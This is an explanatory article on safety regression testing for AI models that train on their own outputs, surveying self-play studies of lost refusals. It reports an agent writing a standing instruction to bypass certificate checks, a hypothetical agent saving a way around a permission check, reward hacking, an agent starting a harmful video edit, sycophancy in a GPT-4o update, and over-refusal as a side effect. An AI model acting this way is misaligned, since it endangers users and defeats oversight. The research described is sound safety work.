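# Safety regression testing for models that train on their own outputs

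## Models trained on their own outputs, and the safety check before each update

Safety regression testing checks whether a new version of an AI model has lost safe behaviour that an earlier version had. It matters more when developers train a model on data that the model itself wrote, scored or selected. Each new version then not only answers users but also produces training data for the next version, and a fault that the test misses can end up in that data.

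Language models learn much of their safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a poisoning, late in training, and further training can unintentionally weaken it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of AI systems that modify themselves, found that every model tested became less safe after training on self-generated data.

A self-improvement pipeline is an automated loop in which a model helps produce the data, rewards or changes used to make its next version. Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement", but some apply it to any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic takes the second view in *When AI builds itself* and adds that AI has not reached that point. Safety regression testing is relevant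 under either definition, because models can become less safe even when people choose the tasks and start each training run.

### One round of the loop

Each round of the pipeline starts with the incumbent, the version currently in use. The incumbent produces many answers to prompts that it receives or writes itself, and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be a program that checks a calculation, a second model, or the incumbent itself under a different prompt. Training on the good answers produces a new version, called the candidate. The last step is the gate, a rule that uses test results to determine whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent and produces the data for the next round. If the candidate is rejected, the old incumbent stays in use and the pipeline runs again.

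The scorer grades single answers, while the gate judges a whole model. A candidate can be unsafe even when its training data look harmless. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that showed no visible sign of it. A scorer would miss such a trait even if it read every answer, but a test of the finished candidate might find it.

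Gong and colleagues describe a round as three operations: generating possible changes, selecting one, and committing it. They do not assume that a committed change improves either capability or safety. A second survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adds an earlier step that diagnoses the current version's weaknesses. In both schemes, the safety check comes just before the change takes effect, which is the last point at which it is easy to stop.

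The simplest form of the loop is supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs. The model answers each problem several times, a filter discards the answers that fail a check, and training raises the probability of the answers that remain. This reinforces correctness, but also any other trait those answers share, such as never questioning the request.

In self-play, the model writes the problems as well as solving them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system around small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input.

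1. The model proposes puzzles, after seeing a few of its earlier ones and an instruction to write something different.
2. A Python interpreter runs the code, discards invalid proposals and supplies the true output.
3. The same model tries to recover a missing part: the output (deduction), a possible input (abduction) or the program (induction).
4. The interpreter checks the answers, and reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the weights for both the proposing and the solving.

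A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for a proposal depends on *p*, the share of several attempts in which the model solves the puzzle. This reward is 1 − *p*, or 0 if the model solves the puzzle every time or never. A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. This encourages the model to propose puzzles that are hard but solvable. Badly formatted responses incur a penalty. With no human-written problems, the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

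Neither reward measures how the model responds to harmful requests, and each update takes effect without first having to pass a check. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a version built on Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta, occasionally produced disturbing chains of thought. They called this the "uh-oh moment" and asked for work on safety-aware training. This is an anecdote, not a measurement, but it shows how a model's scores can rise while something the rewards don't cover goes wrong.

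In repeated preference training, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Gong and colleagues describe two methods, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, in which training uses the model's own judgments, so the standard for judging answers can change as the model changes.

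### Weights, harness and starting point

The loops described so far change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many pipelines keep the weights fixed and change the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. For example, a coding agent changes its harness when it saves a successful trick in its notes and reuses it later.

Safety can also degrade this way. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions and can also revise its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a normal security check rejects. The rewriting agent added a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless, unrelated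 tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

A person can find and delete a bad line in a prompt, but can't do the same with bad behavior learned in the weights, where the practical remedy is to restore an earlier copy or train again. Faults in either place can also lead to faults in the other. Gong and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill and earns high task scores with it. A model that later trains on the agent's records may learn the shortcut, and deleting the skill would then no longer be enough. A safety check that tests only the bare model misses faults in the harness (the prompts, saved skills and other software around the model), and one that tests the model in only one harness may miss a change in the weights that this harness hides.

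Pipelines also differ in where training starts. Some restart each round from the original model and use the latest version only to generate data. Others continue from the latest accepted weights. If θ₀ is the original weights, θₜ the weights after round *t*, and Dₜ the data generated by that version, a restarting pipeline computes θₜ₊₁ = Train(θ₀, Dₜ) and a continuing one computes θₜ₊₁ = Train(θₜ, Dₜ).

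Restarting from the original model each round keeps every candidate within one training run of it, so small changes to the weights can't accumulate directly. The data still come from the latest version, however, and the subliminal-learning results suggest that traits can pass through them. If training continues from the latest version instead, a safety regression can persist through the weights as well as the data. A tester who finds a regression after ten rounds should know which kind of pipeline produced it. With restarts, the place to look is the data, while with continued training the fault may date from any of the ten rounds.

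### What counts as a safety regression

A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour that an earlier version had. The exact definition depends on a fixed population of situations, a fixed rule that labels behaviour in each situation safe or unsafe, and a fixed harness in which the model runs. S(*v*) is the share of these situations in which version *v* behaves safely. Testers compare a candidate *c* with a reference version *r*, which is either the incumbent or some fixed earlier version. The candidate has a safety regression relative to *r* if S(*c*) < S(*r*).

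S(*v*) is a property of the model over the whole population, so testers can only estimate it from a sample. That sample is the safety suite, the set of tests that a gate runs for safety. If the incumbent behaves safely in 96 of 100 test cases and the candidate in 94, the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of a regression. A regression is also defined relative to the predecessor, so a model that has always revealed private data, and still does, has a serious defect but not a regression. The definition applies to one kind of behaviour at a time because a candidate may protect privacy better than its predecessor but resist weapons requests less well, and an average over the two would hide the loss.

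Gong and colleagues describe a similar idea, "safety-property erosion," in which successive updates weaken a constraint that used to hold reliably, even as task performance improves. The definition above needs only a single comparison, and it applies even if the candidate hasn't improved at anything.

A capability regression is a loss of skill, such as in arithmetic or translation. Both surveys distinguish capability regressions from safety regressions, and Gong and colleagues note that forgetting a capability does not by itself imply a loss of safety. A candidate that has lost the ability to write Portuguese may still decline every request it should decline.

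Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do at its best or with its safeguards removed, such as finding software vulnerabilities or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, so a refusal gets in the way of the measurement, whereas in a safety regression test refusals are among the things testers measure. Monitoring after release differs mainly in timing. It covers real use, including requests that no test designer thought of, but it finds a fault only after the faulty version is in use. In a self-training loop, that version may already have generated the next round's training data. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source may not undo effects already embedded in later versions.

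### Refusals, successful attacks and judges

Two measures are common in this field. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer or, when the model uses tools, a harmful action. An attack can be a plain harmful request or a prompt designed to get around the model's training, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks.

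The refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose a suite contains 200 harmful requests, and the model declines 180, gives real help with 12, and answers the other 8 too confusedly to be useful. Its refusal rate is 90 percent and its attack success rate is 6 percent. Testers who counted every non-refusal as a success would report an attack success rate of 10 percent.

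Few teams can have people read thousands of answers in each round, so they usually use a judge model, which scores another model's answers. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which judges' preferences depended on the order of the answers (position bias) or on their style (style bias). A constant bias may partly cancel when the same judge scores both versions, but a bias towards a certain style won't cancel if training has changed the candidate's style. A judge that changes between rounds is worse, because identical answers can receive different scores. To compare versions, testers need to keep the judge fixed and rescore the old answers whenever they replace it.

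A candidate model can refuse fewer requests than the incumbent without being less safe. Suppose the incumbent declines 95 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The candidate declines 95 and 4. A test suite that pools all the requests would count the drop from 115 refusals to 99 as a safety regression, even though the candidate declines just as many harmful requests and is more useful. Scoring the harmless requests separately prevents this error. It also catches a model that declines everything, which would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests.

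In real cases, people disagree about which requests are harmful. A question about the toxicity of a household chemical could come from a worried parent. If the test suite labels it harmful, a candidate that answers it sensibly loses a point. The total score doesn't show that the answer was sensible, so someone has to read the requests on which the two versions differ.

The other hard case is a candidate that complies with harmful requests as often as the incumbent but is more capable of carrying them out. Suppose both versions comply with the same 10 of 200 requests for malicious code, but the incumbent's programs crash and the candidate's run. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the attack success rate rises if the judge counts only working code. This is not a safety regression under the definition, because the incumbent failed through incompetence, which is not a safe behaviour that the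 candidate could lose. The candidate is still more dangerous, and the increase in danger is sometimes larger than a modest fall in refusals would have caused. Measuring that increase is the role of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a gate without one would pass this candidate.

A loss of capability can also look like an improvement in safety. If a candidate has become worse at programming, its malicious code will fail more often, and its attack success rate will fall even if it is just as willing to write such code, or more so. It therefore helps to score compliance, which is what the model agrees to do, separately from usefulness, which is how much the result would help an attacker.

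### From proof to evidence

The idea of checking a self-change before making it is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward expected over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with a proof. When it finds a proof that rewriting now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

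If the machine leaves its code as it is, the old code can keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which is a far stronger claim than that the new version scores higher. The machine must keep its old code when it can't prove this, even if the new version would be a real improvement. Schmidhuber traced this limit to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Limited time and memory further restrict which improvements the machine can prove.

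Such proofs are out of practical reach for a trained network. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and there is no agreed formal definition of a harmful request or a helpful answer from which a proof could start. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that Schmidhuber's formalism can handle uncertainty, since its axioms may include probabilities, but that developers can't obtain an adequate model of a complex learning system or a proof about changes to it. Developers can, however, run the current and proposed versions on sampled cases and count the results, so Wu and colleagues ask for statistical evidence of improvement with a controlled risk of error. They tested this approach on numerical integration and image classification, using scores that measured task success, not safety. Their design also keeps the evaluator and its records where a candidate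 cannot alter them. Schmidhuber's machine has no such restriction and can rewrite its own proof searcher.

How much of the loop now runs without people depends on what is counted. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of model research and development under human supervision, up from none in February 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks, while people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. According to an independent analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), by November Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*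 (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

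## How much safety is lost in repeated self-training

When researchers test a model before and after repeated self-training, the later version usually refuses fewer harmful requests. Many of the reported losses are between 3 and 12 percentage points, and some exceed 25. However, a few models became safer on the same kind of test, and unwanted traits that researchers deliberately planted in a model mostly held steady or faded.

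### Before and after self-play

Absolute Zero, the system in which a model writes and solves its own programming puzzles, has received the most testing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al.) compares four models released by Absolute Zero's developers with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench contain 400, 300 and about 21,000 harmful requests respectively, and the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model scored as safe. For RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code, the table gives refusal rates, and only for the two coding models because the others were not tested on it.

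| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. A drop of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be chance, but a drop of 6 points on 21,000 could not. The largest drops were on requests for malicious code, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before self-play and 1 afterwards. Self-play had trained these models to write working programs, which may be why their safety fell most on requests for programs. Each row covers only one trained model, though, and the drop might have been larger or smaller in a second training run with different random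 choices.

A short round of safety training afterwards restored some of the lost safety. It raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Absolute Zero on four Qwen2.5 models that had already been trained to follow instructions. They also ran R-Zero, another system in which a proposer sets tasks for a solver. Their attack success rate is an average over the same three collections of harmful requests. They also measured resistance to reward hacking, which means pursuing a high rating at the expense of what the rating is for. This test shows the model a memory of past cases in which an action earned good ratings, then presents a case in which that action would hurt someone. One model with such a memory offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

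| Starting model | Loop | Steps | Attack success rate | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Absolute Zero | 130 | 15.6 → 24.1 | 53.7 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 350 | 20.9 → 19.7 | 56.1 → 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Absolute Zero | 350 | 18.2 → 21.1 | 58.5 → 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Absolute Zero | 400 | 13.7 → 15.6 | 73.2 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | 60 | 20.1 → 16.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 |
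| Qwen3-8B-Base | R-Zero | 60 | 19.2 → 12.8 | 61.0 → 34.1 |

Attacks succeeded more often after training in three of the six runs and less often in the other three, including both R-Zero runs. A gate that tested only harmful requests would have accepted both R-Zero models as safer, although their resistance to reward hacking had dropped by about 27 points. The reward-hacking test seems to have only 41 cases, because every score is a multiple of 1/41. The results for the three coding models would then have changed by two or three cases each, and those for the R-Zero models by eleven each.

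Shi and colleagues describe safety as declining in both systems, but R-Zero's attack success rates do not support this. The R-Zero runs were short, and they started from base models, which have had little training in refusing and so have less safety to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two base models in the first table also became less safe.

Self-training can also make a model less safe when it operates a computer. SEAgent learns to use a desktop by training on a curriculum it generates, with new tasks aimed at its recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested it on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, and found that it completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tasks. In one example, the agent refused to edit a horrific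 picture into a video to frighten viewers before self-training, but afterwards it opened the editor and began the edit.

### The course of the loss

Two teams tracked safety during training as well as at the end. Shao and colleagues trained two 7B models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps and scored them on HarmBench every 10 steps. They found a clear downward trend in safety and concluded that the loss is cumulative.

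Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, followed three small instruction-tuned models for 500 steps: Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used Absolute Zero and a second loop, EVOL-RL, in which the model answers each mathematics problem several times and training favours the better answers. If a group of answers earns rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

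Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. Nothing in this formula depends on how the model treats harmful requests.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, all three models started with refusal rates of 96–99%. These rates fell 15–20 points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at about 70–75%. With EVOL-RL, Qwen fell from 99.0% to 69.9%, Gemma from 98.7% to 75.4% and Llama from 96.2% to 72.1%. In a longer run of 5,000 steps, Gemma fell to 61.2%. If the two Gemma runs are comparable, its refusal rate fell by about 4.7 points per 100 steps up to step 500 and about 0.3 per 100 after that. Some theory, discussed later, predicts that the decline would accelerate instead.

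A 25-point loss is far more than Shi and colleagues found. They also ran Absolute Zero on instruction-tuned models for a few hundred steps, but their attack success rates rose by at most 8.5 points. Part of the gap may come from how safety was measured, since a model that stops refusing does not always give a usable harmful answer. The models also differ in family and size. The larger result deserves some caution because Liu and colleagues report the same final score, 69.85%, for Qwen3-4B and a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

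Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of safety during training by penalizing changes to the internal features that drive refusals (fewer than 2% of all features). Refusal rates stayed above 95%, with almost no loss of capability. A model trained this way still needs a gate, because the penalty can also make it refuse harmless requests, up to 18% of them at the setting the researchers chose.

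In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training on mathematics. This took roughly 270 updates, enough that a loss as fast as Liu's should have been visible. Their first check used 10 harmful requests and showed refusals falling by 10 points, which seemed to confirm earlier reports. The drop disappeared when they used 50 requests and sampled four answers to each.

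Xu and colleagues then ran the 50-request test three times on the same stored copies of a model that had trained on its own majority votes. The refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant on its own, but the model was the same each time, so the differences between runs can only come from how its answers were sampled. They concluded that any real change is smaller than about 11 points and declined to say whether there was one. That bound rules out a loss as large as Liu's for this model and method, but not losses of 4.5 to 7.8 points, which Shao and colleagues measured on HarmBench after self-play.

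### Harmless data and lost refusals

These systems trained on mathematics, code and computer tasks that were not meant to teach harm. The idea that such training can weaken refusals predates the work on self-improvement. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on benign instruction data can weaken its refusals. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) cites this result as evidence that safety training is brittle. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined the same question in models trained to reason step by step about mathematics or code, which can reason their way into answering a harmful request.

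Shao and colleagues checked whether bad data could explain the safety losses in Absolute Zero. They examined the puzzles and solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder had produced during self-play and found only benign coding tasks. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correctly solved puzzles, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play.

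Harmless-looking data can therefore reduce safety without a self-training loop, since this model trained on one fixed collection. Shao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure is the root cause. The experiment doesn't settle that, because both versions trained under some objective, and direct imitation may have changed the model more. It was also a single run, and reading the data would not reveal the kind of hidden trait that subliminal learning can transmit.

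Abdel Sadek and colleagues went further and trained models on their own safe answers to harmful requests. They used self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt and an extra cue, in one case just the word "Excellent". The student sees the prompt alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. For a prompt *x*, a cue *f* and an answer *y* that the teacher has written, training reduces

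L = Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ).

Here π stands for the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at position *t*, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. After each update, the student becomes the teacher for the next update.

Phi-4 and Qwen3, each with 14 billion parameters, initially refused or safely answered all 20 training prompts. After four passes through those prompts, Phi-4 complied with 94% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440, up from 26%. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to 97% after six passes. When the student wrote the answers during training, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%.

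Adding the cue to prompts for the original models left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the cue was not a disguised request for help. The self-trained models' scores for grade-school mathematics and following instructions held up, so a gate that checked only capability would have let them through. The compliance figures are close to worst cases, though, because they come from the pass with the highest compliance among those in which the answers still made sense.

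Compliance rose only when the teacher changed along with the student, which suggests that feedback between versions is the cause. In the two controls, fine-tuning the original models on the same safe answers did not raise compliance, and neither did distillation from a teacher with fixed weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each update enlarges the shift.

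In Shao's experiment, by contrast, a fixed collection of data caused a large loss, probably because it contained solved puzzles, which give a model no practice in refusing, rather than refusals. A safety regression can therefore happen without a loop, but in some settings a loop can produce an unsafe model from safe training data.

The effect was milder with realistic feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user told to accept refusals and be positive, and compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but a specially selected set did. When 5 of the 20 prompts were harmful, compliance rose in three of four runs and fell from 31% to 14% in the fourth.

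How safety changes over repeated self-training depends on the training data, and a model's own outputs can also make it refuse far more often. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of political requests cut its unsafe answers on a broader set of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 74%.

### Planted traits mostly hold or fade

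The main evidence against a general snowball effect comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They tested whether an unwanted trait grows when a model that has it trains on its own outputs. The seven traits they tested included sycophancy, misanthropy, general misalignment, a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", and a mystical, gushing tone they called "bliss".

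Each experiment began with a small set of examples that gave the model the trait. That seeded model wrote new examples, which trained the next version, and so on. A judge model scored how strongly each version showed the trait, from 1 to 100. If *s*(M) is the score of a version M, a run counted as amplification when

*s*(M*ⱼ*) − *s*(M_seed) ≥ 15 for some cycle *j* from the fourth onwards.

In the first group of experiments, the models trained on answers to everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and every cycle restarted from the original model. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait stayed roughly level for 20 cycles. Traits sometimes grew, but tiny changes to the setup could prevent this. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished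 by the sixth cycle.

They also reran the cases in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they started from the same seeded model, the lucky trait grew again in none of ten attempts, and sycophancy grew again in five of ten. When they retrained the seeded model as well, neither trait grew again.

A second group of models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate a future in which models learn from web pages that earlier models wrote. Roe and colleagues found 12 cases of amplification in 270 trials, or about 4%. Some of these persisted when the training settings changed, so the effect was less fragile than with questions and answers. In both groups, amplification usually came with a loss of coherence. The highest-scoring model came close to the maximum score, but its answers consisted mostly of emojis. A collapse like that is easy to notice, which makes this route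 to a dangerous model less worrying.

### Restarting and continuing

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer answers from its latest version over answers from the original model. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the model's traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The judge still rated most answers as fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter.

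When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the trait's growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large amount of data per cycle, and even there the growth stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many preference cycles build on one another.

This setup keeps pushing the model in one direction, because the preferred answers always come from the newest version. Real users and judge models are less consistent, but they may still steadily favour some traits. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate, since people tend to like agreement.

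The finding that most traits don't grow doesn't contradict the loss of refusals. Roe and colleagues added a trait to a model and tested whether it got stronger, while the self-play studies measured how much of a model's existing refusal behavior remained after training on unrelated tasks. A model can lose refusals without any added trait getting stronger. The 15-point threshold for amplification would also hide small changes. The scales differ, but that threshold is larger than any of the HarmBench losses in the self-play table.

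The result may still help explain those losses. Restarting pulls every candidate back towards the original model, so traits the original lacks will tend to fade and, by the same logic, refusals it already has should be easier to keep. Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL continue from the latest weights, without this pull. This is only an inference, because none of these studies compared restarting with continuing on refusal rates. Restarting doesn't guarantee that refusals are kept either, since Shao's direct fine-tuning run began from the original weights and lost 18 points in one go.

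### The claim that self-training erodes safety

The broad claim combines several narrower ones, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals.
2. Actual self-improvement loops do weaken them.
3. The loss grows as training continues.
4. Feedback from one version to the next causes loss beyond what the same amount of ordinary training would cause.
5. The same happens in the larger models and more elaborate pipelines of AI companies.

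The finding that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety has the firmest support. Qi and colleagues found this before the current work on self-improvement, and Shao and colleagues reproduced it by directly fine-tuning on self-generated data. It doesn't always happen, since training on random harmless prompts left refusals intact.

In actual self-training loops, Shao et al. and Liu et al. found safety losses in every model they tested. The attack success rates from Shi et al. are split evenly, and the data from Xu et al. fit either a moderate loss or none. It seems fair to expect some safety loss from self-play on code or mathematics, but it may be small and may not show up in every test.

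The main evidence that safety loss grows over time comes from the 200-step and 500-step curves, where refusals keep falling as training continues, although the longest run suggests that most of the loss comes early. Roe and colleagues give good reason not to extend this pattern to every unwanted trait.

The effect of feedback between versions is harder to isolate. The clearest test is the frozen-teacher control by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which feedback accounted for the whole effect. The growth of traits under continued preference training is also consistent with a role for feedback. But ordinary self-play still lacks a decisive comparison, which would train one model on data from its own latest version and another, for the same number of steps, on similar data from a fixed version.

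The extension to larger and commercial systems is the weakest link.

### Model size, random seeds and the missing gate

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models may lose more safety or less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated their self-distillation experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the damage increased with size. Compliance rose by 64 points in the largest model and fell slightly in the smallest. They think larger models react more strongly to the cue, so each update has more to amplify. By contrast, in the Absolute Zero runs by Shi and colleagues, attack success rose most in the 3B model and by only 1.9 points in the 14B model.

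A few results cover larger systems. Shao and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored lower on safety across 2,000 agent tasks after training on environments and planning tasks from a system called AgentGen. In their test of Qwen3-Coder, their largest model at 480 billion parameters, the weights stayed fixed and only the harness changed. An agent built on the model saved strategies from three rounds of software repair. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the malicious-code requests in RedCode-Gen, down from 99.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

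Telling the model to treat the saved notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the starting point. In another harness experiment, 20 rounds of automatic changes to the workflow around a 72B model cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed one, even when the details were harmful. These experiments show that large models can lose safe behaviour across rounds, but they are not evidence about changes in weights.

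All the experiments in this section that changed a model's weights used open-weight models, so they don't show what happens inside a company's own pipeline, which may mix safety examples into every stage of training. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding examples of refusal slowed the decline in safety but made the agent refuse too many harmless requests.

Few of the studies repeated the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three random seeds for their main results. Shi and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs, which reduces only the noise in testing. Xu and colleagues trained the same model three times with the same majority-vote method, and its mathematics accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. If refusal rates vary as much between training runs, some of the smaller losses and gains above could reverse if the training were repeated.

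The tests also focus on whether models refuse plainly harmful requests, a measure with known weaknesses that the next section covers. This focus may miss the larger change, since the R-Zero models were safer against attacks but much easier to mislead with past ratings.

None of these loops had a safety gate, so the measured losses are those of a pipeline that accepts every candidate. A gate might have stopped Liu's models in the first 200 steps, when they were losing refusals fastest. It might also have rejected so many candidates that the models learned little mathematics. These experiments don't show how often that would happen.

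## Choosing the safety tests, and what happens when they saturate

A gate can reject a candidate model only for safety regressions that its test suite measures. The experiments on repeated self-training mostly measured how often models refused plainly harmful requests. A fuller suite also includes harmless requests that the model should answer, tasks in which an agent could cause damage, and tests of honesty and flattery.

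Agents need their own tests, as GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI reported in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. A test set of harmful requests can't detect this change, because the user in these tasks has asked for nothing harmful.

### What the common tests measure

| Test | What the model faces | What the score counts |
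|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | Harmful answers |
| SALAD-Bench | About 21,000 harmful requests | Safe answers |
| RedCode-Gen | 160 requests for malicious code | Refusals and successful attacks |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 tasks for an agent with tools | Tasks handled safely |
| RiOSWorld | Risky tasks on a computer desktop | Unsafe intentions and completed unsafe actions |
| DriftCheck | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts, and toxic answers |
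| OR-Bench Hard-1k | Harmless prompts that sound alarming | Refusals, which are errors here |
| XSTest (harmless part) | 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Full answers |

RiOSWorld has two scores because an agent can try to do something unsafe and fail. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a judge model decided whether the agent intended the unsafe action, and fixed rules checked whether the agent completed it.

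DriftCheck is the closest of these to a purpose-built regression test. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a way to detect safety that a model loses through fine-tuning. The harmful half of its prompts covers violence, hate speech, illegal activity and explicit content. The harmless half contains questions such as who discovered penicillin, which hardly any model would refuse, so a good score doesn't rule out over-refusal. The paper also describes the prompts as matched safe, unsafe and adversarial instructions drawn from other benchmarks, so a team that wants to use DriftCheck should inspect them first.

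OR-Bench is better suited to measuring over-refusal. It has a toxic part, where the model should refuse, and the Hard-1k part, where it should answer. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, score the two parts separately. Their software runs seven benchmarks and averages the refusal rates on harmful requests:

mean refusal rate = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₇) / 7.

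If a candidate's refusal rate falls by 28 points on one benchmark and stays the same on the other six, this average falls by only 4 points. Seth and colleagues therefore treat the average as a description of refusal behaviour and not as proof of safety. A gate needs to check each test separately.

None of the tests in the table covers honesty or flattery. To test honesty, evaluators can compare an agent's report of its work with the log of what it did. To test flattery, they can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion, and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion.

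### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The lack of a test for flattery contributed to one of the best-documented failures of a release process. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

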